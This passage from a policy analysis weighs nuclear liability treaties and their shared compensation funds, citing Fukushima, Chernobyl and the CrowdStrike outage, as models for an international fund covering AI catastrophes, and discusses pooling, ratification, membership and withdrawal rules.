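TEPCO's estimate of the final compensation total rose from ¥12.3 trillion in 2021 to ¥13.8 trillion in March 2026, and Japan's Board of Audit expects further increases, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Cleaning up the plant itself will cost at least another ¥5.8 trillion, but that is the company's own expense and not compensation.

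Estimates for Chernobyl are larger and much less reliable. An often-cited figure of $235 billion covers only Belarus from 1986 to 2015. Tsybulka and Shmeleva (2026) explain in *Социально-экономические последствия катастрофы на Чернобыльской АЭС для Республики Беларусь* that Belarusian institutes and ministries added up the losses up to then, projected the rest, and expressed everything in 1992 prices. About $30 billion is for direct and indirect losses, such as abandoned farmland and factories, and $14 billion is for lost profits. The other $192 billion is extra spending, for example on resettlement, benefits and farming on contaminated soil.

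Only $29 billion of the total covers the years up to 1990, so most of it was a forecast. The dollar figure also depends on a special exchange rate of 25 roubles to the dollar. At 100 roubles, the same damage would come to $59 billion. An official quoted by Belarus.by put the state's actual spending on the consequences between 1990 and 2021 at $19.3 billion.

In *The Financial Costs of the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Disaster*, Samet and Seo (2016) estimated that the disaster cost Belarus, Ukraine and Russia about $700 billion in total over thirty years. Ukraine's official estimate, scaled up to thirty years, was close to the Belarusian one, and roughly a third of the exposed population lived in each of the three countries, so they multiplied the national figure by three. This assumes that Russia's costs were similar, and they call the result uncertain. They also note that the underlying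 estimates seem to leave out much of the lasting psychological harm.

The next table compares these figures with the €1.5 billion available under the Brussels Supplementary Convention and the roughly 418 million SDR in the two tiers of the 1997 convention. Amounts are converted at assumed rates of $1.15 per euro and $1.40 per SDR.

| Loss | Amount ($ billion) | Brussels total would cover | 1997 convention would cover |
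|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, paid by May 2026 | 73 | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Fukushima, expected total | 86 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Chernobyl, Belarus only | 235 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Chernobyl, three countries | 700 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The Chernobyl percentages overstate how much of the losses the treaties would cover, because they compare today's money with losses largely in 1992 prices. The shared tiers alone would have covered even less, under half a percent of the Fukushima payments in either case.

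It might be fairer to test a shared tier against the damage abroad, since host states usually look after their own residents. The size of that damage depends on where the borders are. Samet and Seo list an estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for indirect losses in the rest of Europe in 1986 and 1987, similar to the Brussels total. But Belarus, Ukraine and Russia were then one country. If the same accident happened today, Ukraine would be the host state, and about two-thirds of the $700 billion would count as transboundary damage.

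### What a software failure costs

For AI, the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage is a more useful comparison. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Average losses per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, the estimate counts lost revenue and increased expenses. It leaves out losses to smaller firms, most foreign firms, stranded passengers, and patients whose treatment was delayed. Given these omissions, the worldwide figure of $10 billion mentioned earlier is plausible.

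The Brussels total would have covered about a third of the $5.4 billion, so a fund of that size would be of some use in an event like this one. Victims of the outage had much less to draw on. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of the loss, because large companies carry much of the risk themselves and their policies have low limits. Gorelick (2024) reported that Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, and the analytics firm CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits, roughly 1 percent of Parametrix's figure.

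An AI agent that spread malicious code could keep systems down for longer than a faulty update did. If the same companies had been offline ten times as long, and their losses had grown in proportion, they would have lost $54 billion. Real losses would not grow so evenly, because an airline can rebook passengers and recover some of the revenue after one bad day, but some smaller businesses would fail within two weeks.

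There is no record of losses from AI that could narrow this down. In the Medicare case, officials could not give a figure even for the cost of the investigation. For a pathogen, the nearest precedent is COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Such estimates include a monetary value for deaths and ill health as well as lost output. A negotiator could defend planning for $10 billion or $1 trillion, but would have little evidence for either.

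### The Brussels proportions at larger sums

Under the Brussels treaty, the operator normally provides about 47 percent of the full amount, the host state 33 percent and all members together 20 percent. The table applies these proportions to three larger losses. The last three columns use the Brussels formula to divide the shared tier among the eight members in the earlier illustration. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

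| Total loss | Operator | Host state | Shared tier | US part of shared tier | Norway's part | Kenya's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 20 | 12.7 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 467 | 333 | 200 | 127 | 2.9 | 0.12 |

*Illustration only.*

The shared amounts look affordable, even in the last row. The American federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, and $127 billion is less than 2 percent of that. Norway's contribution would be about 0.6 percent of its GDP, and Kenya's about 0.1 percent. At the same proportions, the $10 billion tier used earlier would correspond to a loss of $50 billion, somewhat less than TEPCO has paid so far.

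The lower tiers are harder to scale. CyberCube estimated insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $400 million to $1.5 billion, potentially the worst single loss in twenty years of cyber insurance, CIO Dive reported. An operator's tier of $4.7 billion would be about three times the top of that range. Insurers can offer more when the risk is familiar. The World Nuclear Association says insurers have suggested another $10 billion to $15 billion of catastrophe cover for reactors, at 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, but only with a narrower definition of damage than the treaties use. For an AI developer, $15 billion of cover would be optimistic. A sum of $467 billion is more than a tenth of the non-life insurance premiums paid worldwide in 2023.

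If the operator's tier stopped at $15 billion and the host and the other members divided the rest in their present ratio of five to three, a $100 billion loss would cost the host $53 billion and the shared tier $32 billion. A $1 trillion loss would cost them $616 billion and $369 billion. The United States could borrow its share, even as host. Norway could not raise $616 billion from its ordinary budget, because that is more than its annual GDP, so it would have to sell a large part of its oil fund. A small country that hosts a large developer would therefore need a limit on its own tier and a bigger shared tier to cover the difference.

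### What states can afford and what they have promised

Japan's response to Fukushima is good evidence of what a rich state can afford. Almost none of the compensation money was in place before the accident. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) records that an indemnity contract with the state paid ¥188.9 billion, or 1.6 percent of the compensation so far. That is close to the fraction the Brussels treaty would have covered. Nearly all the rest, about ¥11.5 trillion, came as grants from a state-backed body the government created afterward.

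The government has made up to ¥15.4 trillion (about $97 billion, or a little over 2 percent of one year's GDP) available through that body. It finances the grants with one-year bank loans and expects to recover the money slowly. Japan's nuclear operators together pay ¥194.6 billion a year toward it, mostly from companies that had nothing to do with the accident. TEPCO pays an additional charge, which was ¥40 billion for the 2025 financial year.

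The state also plans to sell its TEPCO shares for ¥4 trillion, but at the average price in the 2025 financial year they would bring in only about ¥1 trillion. According to 日本時事新聞, the Board of Audit calculates that the state will recover its money by 2050 if everything goes to plan, and by 2065 if the share price and the additional charge do not change. These dates leave out the government's interest costs, which were close to zero for years but would now be about ¥102 billion a year.

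One government provided $97 billion of credit for a single accident. The shared tier of the 1997 convention, which twelve governments guarantee together, is worth about $165 million. Britain's part of it, £6.6 million, equals about three minutes of British public spending. Inability to pay therefore doesn't explain why states have agreed to contribute so little.

The most likely reason is who receives the money. Japan was paying its own residents after a widely televised accident, and it expected its power companies to repay most of the cost. A contributor to a shared tier promises money in advance to strangers abroad and may never recover it. An AI treaty would face the same reluctance. Japan's method of paying first and charging the industry for decades would help only if the industry survived, and shares in a developer that had collapsed would be worth nothing.

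### What pooling does for a treasury

Sharing losses makes each state's cost more predictable but doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose there are ten equal states, each with a 1 percent chance every year of a loss of 100. A state on its own has an expected cost of 1 a year, but in practice it pays nothing for decades and then 100. The usual measure of this unevenness is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical year's cost differs from the average. Here it is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 10.

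If the ten states share every loss equally and their losses are independent, each still pays 1 a year on average, but it pays 10 about once a decade instead of 100 once a century. The standard deviation of its yearly payment falls by a factor of √10, to about 3.

Pooling reduces the standard deviation less if the losses tend to occur together. When the correlation between any two states' losses is *ρ*, the standard deviation is about 10 × √((1 + 9*ρ*) / 10).

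| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each state alone | 1 | 9.9 |
| Full sharing, independent losses | 1 | 3.1 |
| Full sharing, correlation of 0.5 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Full sharing, all hit together | 1 | 9.9 |

In the last row, every state loses 100 in the same year and owes a tenth of the 1,000 total, which is also 100. Each state therefore pays in as much as it lost, and the treaty protects none of them.

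The nuclear conventions share only part of a loss between states, so they steady each state's costs less than full sharing would, even when accidents are independent. Under the Brussels proportions, the operator would pay 47 of each loss of 100 and governments would pay 53. If the host paid the 53 alone, its payments would have a standard deviation of 5.3. If it paid 33 alone and the ten states shared the other 20, the standard deviation would be 3.6, compared with 1.7 if they shared the whole 53. Sharing 20 percent of the loss therefore gives about half the reduction in standard deviation that sharing the governments' whole portion would give.

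Reactor accidents are close to independent. An earthquake in Japan does not damage a plant in France, although a design fault common to many reactors might affect both countries. Some AI accidents would also be close to independent. If one hospital network gave an agent too much access and lost its records, or a locally built system shut down one country's power grid, the other states would be unharmed and able to pay.

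The catastrophes that most need a treaty are probably the ones that would hit every member at once. A defect in a model that banks everywhere use, code that spreads by itself, or a pathogen could do this within days. The CrowdStrike outage did something like this on a small scale. Each treasury would then owe its contribution while paying for emergency help at home and collecting less tax. The earlier finding that $200 billion is affordable assumes a normal year.

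Real cases would often lie between these extremes, because countries do not all depend on the same systems. A fault in an American model would do less direct damage in countries that mostly use Chinese ones, and vice versa. A pool that included both groups would be more stable than one limited to customers of the same few developers, but it would also be the hardest to negotiate.

Even if all the members are hit together, the treaty can still usefully redistribute money from the states that host the risk to those that suffer from it, because contributions need not match losses. Under the Brussels formula, Kenya would provide 0.06 percent of the shared money, and its residents would almost certainly suffer more than 0.06 percent of the damage. This arrangement has to be justified as redistribution rather than as insurance.

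### Is a small fund still worth having?

Supporters of the nuclear conventions can answer that the treaties exist to get the first money to victims quickly and to provide legal certainty, not to pay for an accident as large as Chernobyl. In October 2025 Britain's energy minister, Michael Shanks, defended joining the 1997 convention mainly by citing its liability rules and the benefits for investment and exports. He also told Parliament that no one had yet called on the fund.

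The Fukushima payments give some support to the point about first money. People who have just left their homes need a few thousand dollars immediately more than they need a full settlement in ten years. TEPCO paid ¥156 billion (about $1 billion) in provisional compensation before it had settled claims in full. The Brussels total could have covered all of that, and the two tiers of the 1997 convention could have covered more than half.

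But the shared tier, which other states fund, does not provide that first money, because it pays out last, perhaps months or years after the accident. The need for prompt payment is therefore a good argument for compulsory insurance but a weak one for a shared tier.

A small fund can even slow compensation. If the money clearly will not cover every claim, a court has to estimate the total before deciding what fraction to pay each victim. After Fukushima, the total kept changing. In December 2022, more than eleven years after the accident, an official panel widened compensation for mental distress, and TEPCO expected another 1.5 million people to qualify. The company has made more than 3.6 million settlements and still has about 2,350 people working on claims. It could pay early claimants in full only because the state kept raising the limit on its support.

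Legal certainty is a better defense of the nuclear model because it does not depend on the size of the fund. One liable party, one court and a deadline for claims would be worth having for AI even if the shared tier were empty. Companies would benefit more than victims, though, because the rules would fully protect suppliers from lawsuits but assure victims of a very large accident of only a few percent of their losses.

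An AI treaty could make a small fund more useful by changing the order of payment, so that the shared money goes to victims first, as an advance, and members then reclaim it from the operator and the host state. This would suit AI especially well because it might take years to establish who the operator and host were. A fund of $1 billion, about the size of TEPCO's provisional payments, would cost the United States at most $637 million and Kenya about $600,000 under the Brussels formula, before they recovered anything. If members never identified a developer able to pay or a host state willing to, they would lose the advance permanently, but the maximum loss would be known. The fund would need cash within days, however, so members would have to pay in beforehand or let it borrow against their promises.

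## Whether states would join, and pay when called

A fund that borrows against its members' promises to pay depends on them keeping those promises, and nobody knows whether states would do so after a nuclear accident. Hansard's *Nuclear Installations (Compensation for Nuclear Damage) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) records the British government telling the House of Lords in July 2025 that no state had ever called on the shared tier of the 1997 convention. No state has used the Brussels Supplementary Convention either. Chernobyl and Fukushima did not test the conventions, because the Soviet Union was outside the Brussels system and Japan joined the 1997 convention only after its accident. There is more evidence on how readily states join.

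### Slow to take effect

Members adopted the current Brussels amounts on 12 February 2004, but these did not take effect until 1 January 2022, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the Brussels Supplementary Convention*. The governments had agreed to ratify together, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* reports that they did so at a ceremony on 17 December 2021, along with every other Paris Convention member except Turkey. Ratifying together presumably spared neighbors from having different amounts in force, but it also made everyone wait for the slowest government.

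The 1997 convention took about as long to enter into force, from September 1997 to April 2015. It needed five states with a combined 400,000 megawatts of thermal power, and Japan's acceptance, nearly four years after Fukushima, met that condition. The Energy Industry Times reported that Japan was joining five existing members, so there were already enough states but not enough reactor capacity.

On the same schedule, an AI treaty signed in 2027 would take effect around 2045. Governments can move much faster when they are not promising money. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later.

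A similar capacity threshold for an AI treaty would give the United States a veto. The 400,000 megawatts are roughly a third of the world's reactor capacity. If an AI treaty required members to hold a third of the world's compute, it could not take effect without the United States, because all other countries together have only about 28 percent. A threshold based only on the number of states would avoid this veto, but the treaty might then take effect with very little money.

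### Who is in and who is out

The 1997 convention has twelve members: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, France, Russia and South Korea, which all have large nuclear industries, are not members. In September 2023, before the UK joined, the convention covered about 180 power reactors, according to an IAEA infographic (2023). Worldwide, 415 are in operation, 92 of them in the Paris Convention's sixteen member states, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* (2026).

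About three-quarters of the world's power reactors come under at least one of the liability treaties. The foreword to the IAEA's 2024 *International Expert Group on Nuclear Liability (INLEX)* still describes participation as "too low".

European Union law makes joining slower for some countries. Parts of the 1997 convention fall within the EU's exclusive powers, so Poland and Lithuania need authorization to join from the EU's Council, which must first get the European Parliament's consent. Lithuania signed the convention in 1997 and is still waiting to join. All 27 EU members would probably need the same authorization to join an AI treaty that settled which courts hear claims.

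### What Britain wanted from the treaty

The UK deposited its instrument of accession on 3 October 2025, the first Paris Convention member to do so. The government had just committed £14.2 billion to the Sizewell C power station and over £2.5 billion to small reactors, and it probably joined because it wanted private investors and foreign suppliers to take part. The shared tier of about £120 million is unlikely to have been the attraction, since the Brussels treaty already gave British victims access to far more. Britain would pay its £6.6 million share of the fund only after an accident, and that share is less than 0.05 percent of the Sizewell investment.

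Membership protects those suppliers. If an American part failed in a British reactor, American victims could no longer sue its maker in American courts. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero expected this protection to encourage investment in new plants, help British exporters and reduce the risk of delays to decommissioning. But a member of the Lords pointed out in the debate that, according to the government's own memorandum, insurers might raise operators' premiums by an unknown amount.

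Poland has a similar motive. It plans to start building nuclear power plants in 2027 and has given the contract for the first to an American consortium. Membership would put Poland and the United States under the same liability rules.

AI companies need a treaty like this less than the nuclear industry does. According to the IAEA's foreword, suppliers, investors, lenders and insurers stay out of nuclear projects until someone has dealt with their possible liability. AI developers already sell to banks and hospitals around the world without that assurance, so their governments have little commercial reason to join.

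States that host AI developers could have more to gain from a compensation treaty if courts in many countries began to award large damages against foreign developers. The industry, especially the chip makers and cloud companies that channeling would protect, would then benefit from having a single court and a single liable party. Strict national liability laws might therefore have to come before a treaty. The states where most victims live would have to give up lawsuits in their own courts, and they would expect a good deal of money in return.

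### From notice to payment

Neither nuclear treaty builds up a fund in advance. If a reactor in Romania caused more damage than the national tier of the 1997 convention could cover, the other members would have to pay the rest after the accident.

Article VI would require Romania, as the state whose courts have jurisdiction, to notify the other members as soon as the damage seemed likely to exceed the national tier. The members would then settle the details of payment "without delay". Under Article VII, Romania would ask each government for its contribution only when victims needed the money, and only for as much as they needed. If valid claims used half of the shared tier, Britain would owe £3.3 million instead of £6.6 million.

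The other governments would have to let the transfer through despite any currency controls. Romania alone would distribute the money, under its own procedures, and victims would not have to file separate claims against each source of funds. If a member settled with victims out of court under national rules, the other members would have to recognize the settlement.

The Brussels procedure is almost the same, except that payment falls due when compensation reaches €1.2 billion. The Nuclear Energy Agency suggests in its commentary that each member decide beforehand whether the money will go straight to victims, to the operator or to the operator's insurer.

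The 1997 convention sets no fixed deadline for payment and no penalty for paying late. Under the Brussels treaty, a state may make its operator liable for the full €1.5 billion and use the shared tier to cover the last €300 million. But until the other governments pay, victims can enforce claims only up to a total of €1.2 billion, so late payment can delay their compensation.

Michael Shanks, the British energy minister, told Parliament that after a British nuclear accident the government might have to pay victims up to the full £120 million of the 1997 convention's shared tier and then claim the other states' contributions. The final cost to Britain would range from £6.6 million if every other state paid to £120 million if none did.

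### What if a member refuses?

Members of the 1997 convention must first try to settle any dispute by negotiation. If they fail within six months, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of both procedures when it joins. The UK planned to do so, and noted that several other members had done the same. A government owed money by a member that had opted out would be left with diplomacy.

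Even close allies have worried that some of them would refuse to pay. The OECD's 1992 recommendation asked members of the Brussels convention to promise not to reject a call for funds just because the operator had extra insurance. That dispute would have rested on an obvious gap in the treaty. After an AI catastrophe, a reluctant government could dispute whether AI caused the damage, which state was the host, or whether the incident was an act of war.

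The sums would also make refusal more tempting. If Britain withheld £6.6 million from Romania, it would damage its reputation to save very little. In the $10 billion illustration, the United States would owe $6.4 billion under the Brussels formula. A treasury that owed this much would look harder for a legal objection, and the legislature might refuse to approve the payment.

One remedy would be to require members to pay before disputes are resolved. A standing panel could have thirty days to decide whether an incident qualified, and its decision would oblige every member to pay, though a tribunal could later correct it. Governments would dislike giving a panel this power, but without something like it, the money could arrive years after the hospitals and businesses that needed it had closed.

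### Rehearsing the payment

The Nuclear Energy Agency has run three workshops on compensating victims of an accident. The first, in Paris in November 2001, examined how the Paris and Brussels rules would apply to a simulated accident at the Gravelines power station in northern France. Officials had already used the scenario for a technical emergency exercise. The second, in Bratislava in 2005, used two invented scenarios to examine an accident in a Vienna Convention state.

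The third workshop brought more than 170 people from 33 countries to Bratislava in October 2017. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Third International Workshop on the Indemnification of Damage* (2024), they worked through an imaginary accident that caused damage abroad, from the first notification to the amounts available for compensation. The agency also asked governments how their laws would work, and 29 countries replied, including China.

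The organizers assumed that all the modernized treaties were in force, although the 2004 protocols did not take effect for another four years. This made the workshops more complete but less realistic. They could show lawyers and insurers where rules conflict, but they did not test whether thirteen finance ministries would send money.

More recent work suggests that governments are not fully ready. In April 2026, when the Brussels treaty had been in force for 51 years, a group of experts was still explaining to Paris Convention members how to track when the first two Brussels tiers are used up, which determines when the third can open. Only eight of the sixteen Paris members took part in the meeting, in person or online. The British government told the House of Lords that there was "no established path" for a country that belongs to both supplementary treaties.

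Nuclear officials know roughly what a reactor accident looks like, but governments have a less clear idea of what an AI catastrophe would look like. An AI treaty would therefore need rehearsals before any state relied on it, and these should include small transfers of real money. One rehearsal could require every member to send $1,000 within 72 hours of an imaginary incident. This would show whether each government had an official authorized to pay, a budget line to pay from and a bank that would accept the instruction.

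### Safety as the price of solidarity

A state that shares the cost of accidents has a reason to care how other members prevent them. In the 1990s France insisted on equivalent safety levels among members, but the negotiators settled for a condition that was easier to check. A state with a nuclear installation can join the 1997 convention only if it also belongs to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety.

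That treaty obliges members to maintain a regulator and to submit reports on their plants for other members to review. It has no penalties and does not require every plant to meet the same technical standards. So to join the compensation treaty, a state must belong to a safety treaty but does not have to prove that its plants are safe. France has not joined the 1997 convention, for this reason or another.

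The condition still applies after a state joins. Under Article XXII, if a member with a nuclear installation leaves the safety convention, it ceases to be a member of the compensation convention on the same day. The Brussels treaty instead lets existing members veto new ones, which suits a small group of neighbors but would be hard to use in a worldwide treaty.

States have no comparable treaty on the safety of frontier AI, so a compensation treaty would have to set its own condition for joining. Requiring "equivalent safety" would lead to disputes that are hard to settle, because there is no agreed way to measure a model's safety. Requiring outside testing before release would be more useful, but members would have to agree on the tests and keep them up to date.

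Two simpler requirements could serve as a start. A host state would need an agency with the legal power to inspect a developer and stop a dangerous system, and a law requiring developers to report serious incidents within days. Other members could check both by reading the state's legislation, but they could not learn from it how well the agency worked. States without a frontier developer would be exempt, just as states without reactors need not join the nuclear safety convention.

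The compensation system would also depend on prompt reporting, because a government can't notify other members of damage it doesn't know about. Australia did not learn of the Medicare break-in for 84 days.

But automatic exit would be a poor rule for AI. If the United States repealed its reporting law and so dropped out, the shared tier would lose most of its money just as the risk increased. A better rule would keep the state in the treaty and make it bear the full cost of any incident it hosted, on top of its ordinary contributions, until it restored the law. American negotiators would probably resist, or ask for a clause that accepted their existing law, as they did in the nuclear talks.

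### With or without the United States and China

Tran writes that an AI arms race increasingly shapes the international order and makes it hard for states to act together on liability. Governments want to keep control of a strategic technology, and in a sudden crisis they may act alone or seek an advantage. But Tran also thinks that an extreme danger could open "a narrow but consequential window" for cooperation, because no government could deal with such a danger alone. Tran cites the International Monetary Fund's role in coordinating governments after financial crises as a precedent.

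Chernobyl led to the Joint Protocol of 1988 and the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which Japan joined after Fukushima. But no disaster has brought the main nuclear rivals into one compensation fund. The United States belongs to the 1997 convention, while China and Russia do not. China would owe a modest amount under that treaty, so cost is probably not what keeps it out.

The table uses the eight members from the earlier illustration and removes one or both of the leading AI powers. The middle column keeps the charge per chip constant, as under the 1997 convention. The last column keeps the tier at $10 billion, as under the Brussels treaty. Amounts are in billions of dollars, before any ceiling.

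| Members | Raised at a constant charge per chip | Largest bill if the tier stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 10.0 | 6.4 (United States) |
| Without China | 8.5 | 7.7 (United States) |
| Without the United States | 2.3 | 5.6 (China) |
| Without either | 0.8 | 6.5 (EU) |

*Illustration only.*

A treaty with both countries would cover nearly all the leading developers, and the two countries together hold about 92 percent of the group's compute. This treaty is also the hardest to imagine at present. China would have to declare its smuggled chips to the United States, whose export controls the smugglers had broken. Each government would promise to pay for accidents at its rival's companies, which it could not inspect. Either might also suspect that a supposed accident was an attack.

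An American-led treaty without China would raise almost as much money and would look more like the 1997 convention. One obstacle is that Congress would find it awkward to offer billions to foreign victims of AI companies that Washington has refused to absolve of responsibility. The government could resolve this by recovering its contribution from the AI industry, as American law already provides for foreign nuclear accidents. The treaty would still not cover damage caused by Chinese developers if it kept the nuclear rule that the liable operator must be in a member state.

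China could lead a treaty without the United States, perhaps with countries that rely mainly on Chinese systems, but it would have to provide most of the money. Nothing in China's record on nuclear liability suggests that it wants this role. It might want it if the promise of compensation helped its companies win customers abroad.

If both powers stayed out, the nuclear rule about operators would make the treaty nearly useless, because most serious incidents would probably involve American or Chinese developers. The remaining states would have to drop that rule and insure their own residents against AI damage from anywhere. Potential victims would then be pooling their own money instead of charging the states that host the risk. The EU would owe $6.5 billion and Norway about $1.5 billion toward a $10 billion tier, and they would probably refuse to pay. A $1 billion fund for emergency advances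 would cost them a tenth as much, and members could then try to recover the money from the developer in court.

This last version seems the most feasible of the four in the near future, because it does not depend on either rival. But it would also do the least to make developers or their governments more careful.

### Paying in advance

If members paid part of their shares into a fund beforehand, no government could withhold that part after a catastrophe. Suppose the United States then refused to pay what it still owed toward the $10 billion tier, with shares set by the Brussels formula. If members had only promised their shares, the others would provide $3.6 billion. If every member had paid a fifth beforehand, the fund would already hold $2 billion and the others would owe another $2.9 billion, for a total of $4.9 billion for victims.

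Prepayment would protect victims even more if the catastrophe hurt every member's budget at once. Leaving money idle, the usual objection to prepayment, matters less for governments than for companies, because a government could borrow its share and the fund could invest it in government bonds, earning roughly enough interest to offset the interest on the loan. The political obstacle is greater, because prepayment would compete with schools and pensions in this year's budget, whereas a promise to pay later is easy to leave out.

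Members would also have to agree on where to keep the money. China would hardly leave billions in an account that the United States could freeze, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese bank. A group of allies could agree more easily. It could collect perhaps a tenth of the money in cash for immediate advances and rely on promises for the rest, as long as members accepted quick and binding decisions on when to pay.

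### Leaving the treaty

Any member can leave the 1997 convention by giving one year's notice, but it must still help pay for accidents that happen before its exit takes effect. A state that leaves the Paris Convention cannot remain a member of the Brussels treaty.

A year's notice works reasonably well for reactors because the danger from a power station changes slowly and the other members have time to adjust. In AI, a government could learn from a developer's internal tests that a new model was unusually dangerous, give notice, and leave the treaty a year later while copies of the model were still running worldwide. If one of those copies then caused a catastrophe, the state would owe nothing because the incident happened after its withdrawal.

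An AI treaty could prevent this by tying the obligation to when a developer first used or released the model. A state that left would still have to contribute, perhaps for five years, to compensation for harm caused by models first used or released while it was a member. The treaty would need to specify how much retraining turns an old model into a new one. Otherwise, a developer could end the obligation early with a minor update. A prepaid fund could also keep a departing member's deposit until the five years were over.
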